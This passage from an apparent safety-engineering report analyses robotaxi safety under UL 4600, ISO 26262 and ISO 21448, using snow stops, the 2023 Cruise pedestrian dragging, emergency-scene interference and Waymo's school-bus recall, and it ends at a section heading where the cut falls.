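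Koopman and Widen think it is harder for a vehicle to recognise that it has exceeded its limits than to stop. Snow is one of the easier conditions to recognise, because the developer knows what to look for and can supplement the vehicle's sensors with a weather service. If the safety case relies on that service, the service becomes part of the item.

The in-lane stop in UL's example is easy for the vehicle because it doesn't have to change lanes on a slippery road or find a kerb under the snow. But it leaves the car where other drivers expect traffic to be moving. Snow also severely reduces the braking force available to those drivers, as Fraunhofer's *safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* notes in a study of one vehicle following another. At 50 km/h, a car that can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared brakes to a stop in about 12 metres. If snow cuts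 that to 2 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure, the car needs about 48 metres. Both distances exclude how far the car travels before the driver reacts.

The state a vehicle reaches after a minimal risk manoeuvre is called a *minimal risk condition*. It is only the least risky option in the circumstances, and may still be too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin report a proposal to judge its acceptability by how often vehicles make such stops, how risky the stopping position is and how reliably someone resolves the situation afterwards. UL's example covers the first two but not the third. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. A car that stopped because of snow could therefore stand in its lane for hours, and the longer it stands there, the more likely another driver is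 to hit it.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes several robotaxis that pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024. They partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and restricted other drivers' view ahead, and a police officer had to intervene. The vehicles stopped as intended, so an analysis of malfunctions alone could easily have missed the problem.

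### How rare is rare enough?

The developer also needs evidence that unexpected snow is rare. Weather records for the service area can help, but a yearly count of snowy days is not enough. If the company keeps its fleet off the road whenever snow is forecast, only unforecast snow during operating hours matters. The evidence applies only to that service area, so a safety case that is acceptable in one city could be unacceptable for the same vehicle in a city where it snows more often.

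Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. A company runs 500 vehicles in a city with 4 unexpected snowfalls a year, and each snowfall catches 30% of the fleet on the road:

500 × 4 × 0.30 = 600 in-lane stops a year.

If 1 stop in 10,000 leads to a harmful collision, the company should expect

600 / 10,000 = 0.06 harmful collisions a year,

or about one every 17 years.

This assumes that every vehicle notices the snow. If vehicles miss it on 2% of those 600 occasions, 12 a year keep driving in conditions they were not built for. If 1 in 500 of these trips ends in a harmful collision, that adds 12 / 500 = 0.024 collisions a year. At a 20% miss rate, the figure would be 0.24, four times the risk from all 600 stops. A developer could therefore improve safety more by improving detection than by making the stop gentler.

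The developer then adds the snow risk to the vehicle's other risks, as UL 4600 highly recommends. For the same imaginary fleet, the sum might look like this:

| Source of risk | Expected harmful collisions a year |
|---|---|
| Driving errors within the ODD | 0.50 |
| Hardware and software faults | 0.10 |
| In-lane stops in snow | 0.06 |
| Snow that vehicles fail to notice | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.68 |

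Suppose the developer sets its limit at 0.75. The total risk from snow is just under that. If 1 stop in 4,000 caused a harmful collision instead of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 0.77, and the developer could no longer call the item acceptably safe by its own standard. The table also counts all harmful collisions equally, but a real safety case would have to separate minor injuries from deaths.

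### Checking the assumption in service

The developer can check the prediction of 600 stops once the vehicles are in service. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A count of snow stops with no threshold would be a useful statistic but not an SPI.

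In this example, the claim is that the fleet makes no more than 600 in-lane stops in snow each year. Data from a single vehicle can't show whether that is true, so the company has to count stops across the fleet. Suppose it counts 900 in a year. Based on their reading of UL 4600, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the company should look for the root cause, update the safety case and, if necessary, change the vehicles or how it operates them. Restrictions can range from lower speeds to a smaller service area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

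The right response depends on the cause, and several causes could produce the same count:

- Six unexpected snowfalls came instead of four. The company may have to revise its weather estimate or withdraw vehicles at a lower forecast probability of snow.
- Each snowfall caught 45% of the fleet on the road instead of 30%. Recalling vehicles sooner might help.
- The fleet grew to 750 vehicles. The claim should have allowed for growth, for example by setting a limit per vehicle.
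- Vehicles mistook heavy rain for snow and stopped 300 times without need. The detection software needs work.

Loba and colleagues distinguish recalibrating a threshold from changing the argument or the system, for instance by narrowing the ODD or adding sensors. Recalibration can be legitimate, especially early in commercial service, when the first thresholds rest on limited experience. At 900 stops, the expected collisions from stopping rise to 0.09 a year and the fleet's total is still below 0.75, so the developer could argue for a higher threshold. But it has to redo this calculation first, since raising the threshold simply because the fleet crossed it would defeat its purpose.

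If unexpected snowfalls average four a year and arrive independently, about 37% of years will have five or more by chance. The count would exceed 600 in those years even if the developer's long-term estimate were exactly right. A claim about the average over several years would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real change in the weather. The developer has to choose between a yearly count and a multi-year average when it writes the claim.

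The estimate of 1 harmful collision in 10,000 stops is much harder to check. At 600 stops a year, the fleet would need about 50 years without a harmful collision to support that rate with 95% confidence. Collisions are a *lagging* indicator because they reveal a problem only after the harm. Ratiu and colleagues point out that UL 4600 also requires *leading* indicators, which give earlier warning. For snow stops, the company could count how often drivers behind a stopped car brake hard or swerve. It could also track how often vehicles miss snowfall and how often a triggered manoeuvre ends in a stop, as Loba and colleagues suggest.

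### Unpaved roads and missing lane markings

Unexpected snow can fall anywhere in the service area, so the developer argues that the vehicle can cope with it. In UL's example of unpaved roads, the developer instead relies on the map and geofence to keep the vehicle away. Repaving is an intermediate case, because the developer has to quickly identify any road that has lost its markings.

How quickly the company needs to learn of a repaving job depends on how often its vehicles use the road. Suppose the service area has 40 repaving jobs a year, the company takes 6 hours on average to learn of each one, and 10 of its vehicles use each affected road every hour. Its vehicles then drive onto an unmarked road 40 × 6 × 10 = 2,400 times a year. If the city's road department notified the company within an hour, the number would fall to at most 400. The developer would still have to show what the vehicle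 does on those occasions, as it must for snow. The number of times vehicles drive onto roads whose markings don't match the map would be a good safety performance indicator.

A vehicle's own driving decisions can also take it off the marked road. In another of UL's examples, a truck drives over a paved median to get around a blockage and may end up in an oncoming lane or off the road. A map of unpaved roads would not prevent that. Under UL 4600, the developer cannot assume by default that lanes and markings will be there, so if the vehicle needs them, the safety case must specifically rule out operation without them.

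### Conditions nobody listed

Snow and roadworks are easy to name in advance, but Koopman's *heavy-tail* argument concerns hazards that are each so rare that developers may never encounter them before release, yet so numerous that together they pose a serious risk. Koopman uses two imaginary vehicles to illustrate the argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Each completes a billion miles of testing and initially meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 surprises in all.

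The first vehicle faces only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The test fleet meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. The second vehicle faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing turns up about as many surprises, but they include only about 1% of the kinds. Even if every fix works, 99,000 kinds remain, and the distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles, so the vehicle is almost as dangerous as before.

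The argument depends on which vehicle is closer to reality, and we can't tell that from the arithmetic. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides. The second example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, but a good fix may help with many similar situations. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. He concludes only that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone.

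Koopman has since become more pessimistic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay, he doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. One reason is that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a portable one, but a car may drive on after stopping in the first case and must wait in the second. Adding more pictures of people and stop signs to the training data may not teach it the difference.

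The remedy for snow, stopping when unsure, works in unlisted conditions only if the vehicle detects its own uncertainty. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. When a vehicle does recognise a problem, companies use remote assistants to help it, but the assistants need time to understand the scene and can make mistakes. They may also have to help many vehicles at once. In the snow example, one snowfall stops 150 cars, all of which may need help within the same hour.

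Koopman and Widen consider UL 4600 more comprehensive than ISO 21448 because it accounts for the substantial uncertainty that may remain when a vehicle is released, and requires safety performance indicators and feedback from the field to manage it. They say ISO 21448 allows for improvement after release but presumes that the vehicle already poses no unreasonable risk by then.

Monitoring can't find all the rare hazards either. If each of the 500 robotaxis drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 25 million. It would encounter any particular surprise from Koopman's second example about once every 4,000 years, but it would encounter about 25 surprises of some kind every year. That is enough to estimate how often surprises occur in total, so the developer can learn whether the overall risk is higher than the level given in the safety case, even if it never sees the same surprise twice.

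This only works if the indicators detect the surprises. Ratiu and colleagues raise the objection that no set of indicators may be sufficient in an open and changing world, and that a warning may come too late to prevent a loss. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by checking for losses that the lower-level measures gave no warning of. Such a check can improve the next set of indicators, but only after a loss has occurred. If the total is too high and the distribution of surprises is heavy-tailed, fixing the observed surprises one by one will barely reduce it. The developer may then have to limit where and when the vehicles drive, or take them off the road.

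## The Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

A car that stops in a traffic lane endangers the people behind it, as in the snow example, so developers often program their vehicles to leave the lane when they can. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was following such a program when it dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

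Most public information about the crash comes from an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a heavily redacted technical analysis. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from both parts. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

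### Nine seconds on 5th Street

At 9:29 pm, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light where 5th Street meets Market Street. It had nobody on board and was in the kerb lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction.

A woman then stepped onto the crossing on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for over a second and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

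| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
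| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, about half a second earlier than it did. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need more than a second to react. But Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the latest time the robotaxi could have started to brake and still missed her.

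At −4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. Koopman adds that the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing in front of it, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. A more cautious approach would have left more margin for unexpected events.

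### What the software misclassified

The software began correctly tracking the woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact. After the Nissan hit her, it tracked her only intermittently. By the time the robotaxi braked, the software had registered only "occupied space" on the road ahead.

Cruise's software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, but this did not cause the dragging. It based its response to a collision partly on the type of object, the location of the impact and the estimated severity. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, so an unidentified object counted the same as a pedestrian.

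Just before impact, most of her body was hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on. They detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Because of this, it selected an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop. Exponent identifies the error about her position as the root cause of the second movement.

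A map error contributed to the dragging. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre it had selected did not require it to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot. If the software had identified the impact location correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. A system that monitors for malfunctions finally stopped the car. One rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others because her legs were in the way, and the system responded as it would to a degraded vehicle. Otherwise the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A safeguard against malfunctions limited the harm, although Exponent found no hardware failure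 or software fault that could have contributed to the event.

### Why the car was meant to pull over

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company designed its post-collision manoeuvre to minimise safety risks and other disruption. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay put. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door in busy traffic, since a car stopped in the lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may also have influenced the design.

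None of this explains why the car had to move after only a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a short wait for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging and blocked the lane for only a little longer. A car that has just hit someone should wait for remote assistance before moving, even though that assistance can be slow when many cars need it at once.

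### The recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Cruise's remedy was to update the Collision Detection Subsystem, the software that detects a collision and chooses the response. Cruise stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The company sent the update over the air and did not have to replace any sensors or brakes, according to *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

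The remedy confirms that the dragging resulted from the choice of response, but it doesn't show whether Cruise made the software better at locating an impact or only less likely to move after one. On the recall form, the entry under "Description of the Cause" is "NR", for not reported.

The recall also did not address the first impact. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's vehicles took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations. The software's failure to anticipate the collision in the next lane therefore never led to a separate recall.

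Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, an illustrative figure, the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles a year. The expected number of such collisions would then range from about one every two years to almost five a year. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles before the accident. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, but only about 5% at one per 100 million. A single accident isn't enough to determine the rate, but this one fits the higher rate in Cruise's range better.

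### Did the robotaxi malfunction?

Under ISO 26262, the dragging was a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour caused it, and the standard defines such behaviour relative to design intent. The car carried out a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed, but nobody at Cruise intended it to drag a person.

The software did what its developers had programmed it to do after a side impact, which is a reason not to call this a malfunction. Cruise's staff took this position at first. Their talking points for a meeting with NHTSA the day after the accident included the sentence "We have not identified a fault in AV response", and preparation notes called a pullover the "design response".

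The purpose of the definition is also a good reason to leave the general wish to avoid injuries out of the design intent. No developer intends to injure anyone, so if that wish were included, every injury that a car caused would be a malfunction, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies in a car without faults, would have little left to cover. Engineers also need an intent they can test, and "never drag a person" doesn't specify what the software should do when its sensors can't locate the person.

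The opposite case can rest on Cruise's own design, which called for an emergency stop if the software had identified the frontal impact correctly. The car hit the woman with its front bumper and then pulled over, which its designers had specifically meant to avoid. ISO 26262 counts unintended behaviour as well as failure, so the lack of a broken part does not settle the matter. Cruise wrote in the recall filing that the car may pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". The mislabelled lane edge also looks like an ordinary error that someone could have found by comparing the map with the street.

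The disagreement comes down to whether design intent refers to events in the world or to the software's classification of them. Here are two ways to write the same requirement:

- After a frontal collision with a person, the car remains stationary.
- After a collision that the software classifies as frontal and involving a person, the car remains stationary.

The robotaxi violated the first requirement but not the second. The first better describes what Cruise intended, because the distinction between front and side is meant to protect someone who may be under the car, and only the person's actual position matters for that. On this reading, the dragging was a malfunction.

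This conclusion depends on Cruise having planned for frontal impacts. If another developer had never considered them and had specified a pullover after every collision, its car would have dragged the woman in the same way without violating any specific intent. Fewer behaviors can therefore count as malfunctions when a developer plans less thoroughly.

Even if the team treats an unwanted pullover as a malfunction, ISO 26262 may require little. The injury could be fatal (S3) and nobody is at the wheel (C3), but a person is very rarely under a car that has just stopped, so a team might choose E1 for exposure. These ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A, the least strict level. The ratings are only illustrative, but they show how the rarity of the situation can offset the severity of the injury.

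### The same event under IEC 61508 and ISO 21448

In IEC 61508 terms, the robotaxi resembles a press that restarts with a hand under the ram, and the post-collision response is the safety function that should have kept it still. This analysis would be most useful if the engineers had specified "no movement until the area under the car is clear", and less useful if they had assumed that pulling over was always safe.

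ISO 21448 covers the dragging without any dispute about intent. The car's poor view of objects close to its bumper was a performance insufficiency, and a person on the ground in front of it was the triggering condition. The specification was arguably insufficient too, because it let the car move before anyone had established where the pedestrian was. Koopman likewise cites the lack of any identified hardware or software failure as a reason to account for functional insufficiencies.

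A team that followed ISO 21448 would still have had to think of the scenario or discover it in testing. Some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The team only had to foresee that a car might hit someone and lose track of them; the exact sequence was much harder to foresee.

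### What UL 4600 would have prompted

Under UL 4600, the woman's injury is a loss, so the developer has to address the risk whether or not the car malfunctioned. Several entries in the scope clause help the developer ask the right questions about that risk.

Entry b, on misleading sensor data, should lead a developer to ask what the car will do if its sensors give the wrong position for a person it has just hit. Entry f covers human contributions to risk, in which UL includes the acts and omissions of pedestrians and other road users. It therefore covers both a woman who crosses against the signal and a driver who fails to brake for her. Entry c, on inaccurate data, could cover the mislabelled map, although its listed examples do not include maps.

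The third edition, published about six months before the accident, also added requirements on what happens after an incident. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) lists hazards from activating or energising a vehicle's functions among the additions. Driving off with someone underneath would be an example. The affected software dates back to October 2021, so its original design could not have followed these additions, but a developer could have used them to review it later.

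Another added prompt covers crashed vehicles left in unsafe positions. A developer could address it by making the car pull over after a collision, which is what Cruise's car did. The prompts therefore conflict here, and a developer who works through them one at a time might not notice.

### How a developer could have met the standard on paper

A hypothetical safety case for a similar robotaxi claims that the car stays still after hitting a person head-on, and supports the claim with hundreds of simulated collisions. In all of them the pedestrian is upright when the car hits, so the lidar detects the person clearly and the software always triggers an emergency stop. The case also addresses misleading sensor data by citing the car's several kinds of sensor, and careless drivers by showing that the car avoids them.

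A safety case could have an answer to every prompt in UL 4600, all backed by accurate evidence, and still include no test that combines a careless driver, a person on the ground and a blocked view. The development team or the independent assessor might notice during their assessments that no simulation included a person lying down. The standard makes them more likely to notice this but can't guarantee it.

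A developer could even find the hazard and accept it. If its analysis produced Cruise's estimate of one dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, it could argue that the risk was low enough to leave the software unchanged. UL 4600 sets no limit that would rule this out. An assessor could still object that waiting a few seconds would remove most of the risk with little downside.

Safety performance indicators might have given a warning before anyone was hurt. A useful leading indicator would be how often the software misjudges the location of an impact. The developer could measure this by comparing the software's classification with the video after every collision, including minor bumps with other cars and objects, which are much more common than collisions with pedestrians. This would work only if some of the minor collisions involved objects low against the bumper, so the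 developer would also need to stage such impacts with dummies on a closed course.

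## Robotaxis that block emergency crews or pass stopped school buses

By early August 2023, two months before the Cruise accident, emergency responders in San Francisco had reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work. By the end of the month, the fire department had counted 74. Koopman and Widen say nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, although they also describe a robotaxi that collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. Often the vehicle stopped in a crew's way or drove into a closed scene without hitting anything. In one case, it dragged fallen power lines and yellow barrier tape down the street. These incidents were dangerous because they delayed crews and made firefighters deal with a car instead of the emergency.

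Three years later, on 8 July 2026, NHTSA, part of the US Department of Transportation, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and announced meetings to hear their solutions.

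The letter named no companies or incidents (Carrier Management, 2026) and specified no penalties (The Next Web, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). But Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified the target as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities. The letter also gave no incident counts, so it doesn't show whether interference had grown faster than the fleets.

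In December 2024, *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that an independent evaluation had found the company's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. These skills help less at a scene marked only by cones and flares than when a car meets a fire engine on the road. In November 2026 a Waymo failed to recognise a highway patrol blockade on a San Francisco freeway, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but California ordered the company off its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway driving across the country.

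In its letter, NHTSA calls the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the label "edge case". "Functional insufficiency" is ISO 21448's term, and it fits a car that doesn't recognise flares. It fits less well when a car blocks an ambulance, because ISO 21448, as Koopman and Widen read it, generally assumes that losses will come from crashes. A team looking for crashes may miss the harm to a patient who dies because the ambulance was late.

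### How a cautious stop endangers other people

A robotaxi that can't handle the situation ahead may stop, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. But the car still occupies the road, as with the in-lane stops in snow, and people who need that road in an emergency can't wait. The stop then moves risk from people near the car to a patient who may be several streets away. Crews also have nobody to spare for a stalled car, as NHTSA's administrator pointed out (Transport Topics, 2026).

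This example uses invented numbers to show how much location matters when a robotaxi can't interpret the road ahead and must either creep forward or stop. On an ordinary street, 1 stop in 1,000 delays an emergency crew, compared with 1 in 4 beside a burning building. In both places, 1 delay in 1,000 leads to a death or serious injury.

| Deaths and serious injuries per million encounters | Ordinary street | Burning building |
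|---|---|---|
| Creeping forward: from collisions | 20 | 100 |
| Stopping: from collisions | 5 | 5 |
| Stopping: from delays to crews | 1 | 250 |
| Stopping: total | 6 | 255 |

Stopping is clearly better on the ordinary street, but at the fire it is about two and a half times as dangerous as creeping forward, even though creeping forward is five times as dangerous there as elsewhere. A developer who counted only collisions would make the car stop in both places. It would be better to avoid the choice. Koopman and Widen point out that a human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead might take another street.

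Koopman and Widen (2024) say in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that developers' analysis of a stop should include what happens afterward, such as a train or another vehicle hitting the stationary car, or disruption to emergency services.

UL 4600's scope clause describes a very similar scene, with hoses on the road, dead traffic signals and injured people calling for driverless taxis. A developer could address what the car might hit and whom it might pick up by making it halt at the first hose. The safety case would still be incomplete, because the overall risk has to be acceptable and the stopped car may block an ambulance.

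Dead traffic signals can also affect many vehicles at once. In December 2025, robotaxis reportedly stalled at dark signals during a power cut in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen had warned in 2024 that a large power cut or an overloaded mobile network could make hundreds of cars fail at the same time, which is unlikely to happen with human drivers. A milder case had already occurred in San Francisco in August 2023, when a line of robotaxis stalled, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the phone network.

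A safety case that adds up average risks can understate the risk of such events. Suppose a fleet makes 300 unplanned stops a year. If they are spread over the year, other drivers can usually get round each car. If all 300 happen on one evening, they may close off a district while ambulances are also struggling with unlit traffic signals. The yearly count is the same, but the harm per stop is much greater, so the developer has to estimate the risk of a mass stoppage separately.

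### Cars that moved when they should have stayed

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with robotaxis failing to stop. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Georgia passed a bus with its stop arm extended. Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already occurred.

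Waymo explained the problem in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on past the flashing lights. Like Cruise's pullover, the feature was meant to reduce disruption but created a new danger.

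Waymo's monitoring worked as a leading indicator should. It found the first known case on 22 September, three days before the first related police citation. But the company didn't start deploying the fix until 5 November, and by 14 November its cars had received 12 citations. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. None of the incidents covered by the recall involved a collision.

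The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

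The incidents continued, including one in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

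The recall had changed what the car should do once it knew that a school bus was loading, but that couldn't help when a remote assistant gave the car the wrong answer. Under UL 4600, remote assistance is part of the item, so the safety case has to address such mistakes. In March 2026, Senator Edward Markey urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after finding that companies' standards and required qualifications for these workers varied widely (Markey, 2026).

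NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That suggests an improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time.

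### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen argue from incidents like these that the definitions in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are all too narrow. They identify four gaps, each of which corresponds to a job that human drivers used to do:

- coping with an open world, where a vehicle meets things that its training didn't cover, such as barrier tape that the software treats as a harmless strip of plastic;
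- enforcing the vehicle's own operating limits;
- fitting into an "ad hoc" system of systems, meaning the unplanned mix of traffic, fire crews and signals that the developer doesn't control;
- meeting legal and ethical constraints, even where breaking them might lower the total risk.

UL 4600 deals with parts of this list, but its definition of a safety case still refers to a "given environment", and its definition of risk concerns a single loss event and not a pattern of them. Koopman and Widen propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints. Shortened, their main definitions are:

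| Term | Proposed meaning | Main change from UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Meets all safety constraints, as the safety case shows | A low overall risk is no longer enough |
| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholder requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system | A new core term |
| Risk | The probability of a loss or pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders | Patterns count, and importance replaces severity |
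| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and negative effects on society | Wider social costs count |
| Safety case | An argument that safety engineering has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints | No limit to a given environment |

A limit on total risk would typically remain as one constraint. Another might require a robotaxi to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates. A third might keep robotaxis off a street where one has just got stuck. Koopman and Widen prefer such rules because a vehicle developer rarely has the resources to analyse every hazard in the whole traffic system. They present the definitions as the start of a discussion.

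Waymo's recall replaced a trade-off with a constraint. The old software could weigh the duty to stay stopped for a school bus against the aim of keeping out of other vehicles' way, whereas the updated software puts staying stopped first. An assessor can check this rule with a video of a single encounter, which is much easier than estimating how many children the old trade-off might have injured. But the rule works only if the car correctly identifies when it applies, and on 12 January the remote assistant told the car that it did not apply.

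Constraints can also conflict. If a fire engine comes up behind a robotaxi that has stopped for a school bus, one rule requires the car to leave the lane and the other requires it to stay still. The developer has to decide which rule takes priority by weighing a delayed fire engine against a danger to children, a kind of trade-off that the constraints were supposed to remove.

The proposed definitions are also less clear about whose requirements count. Austin's school district, a stakeholder, asked Waymo to stop driving at certain hours, and Waymo declined. If every such request is a safety constraint, Waymo's cars were not acceptably safe in Austin after that refusal. Otherwise, someone has to choose which requests count, and the definitions don't specify who.

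"Negative effects on society" is similarly open-ended. Koopman and Widen's examples of safety problems include robotaxis that attract passengers away from public transport, which is much safer per mile than driving. This may be a real loss, but an engineer can do little about it by changing the vehicle. The definition allows some losses to have very low severity, which would help a developer disregard this one.

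### What "loss" already covers

UL 4600's existing definition of loss covers most of the physical danger in these incidents. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the patient may die, and a death is a loss whether or not the car touched anyone. The same reasoning applies to a child endangered when a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus. Neither case requires a new definition, but developers have to consider harm beyond the car's own collisions.

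Under UL 4600, the five minutes a firefighter spends moving a robotaxi are not a loss if nobody suffers as a result. The standard's definition also excludes the unfairness of concentrating risk on one group. Of the 74 incidents in San Francisco, 11 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is weak evidence of unfair treatment, since the Tenderloin also has some of the busiest emergency services in the United States, but adding up losses would not reveal such a pattern.

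The definition of "acceptable" is a bigger problem than the definition of "loss", because UL 4600 ties it only to the overall risk. A developer could estimate that its cars will cause a few deaths by blocking ambulances, show that they prevent many more by avoiding crashes, and not fix the blocking. UL 4600 lets developers set separate limits for ambulances and school buses, and a careful developer would set them, but the standard's definition of "acceptable" doesn't require them. UL could fix much of this by keeping its definition of "loss" and adding prompts that require separate limits for emergency response and for vulnerable groups, which is a smaller change than Koopman and Widen propose.

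### Fewer crashes on average

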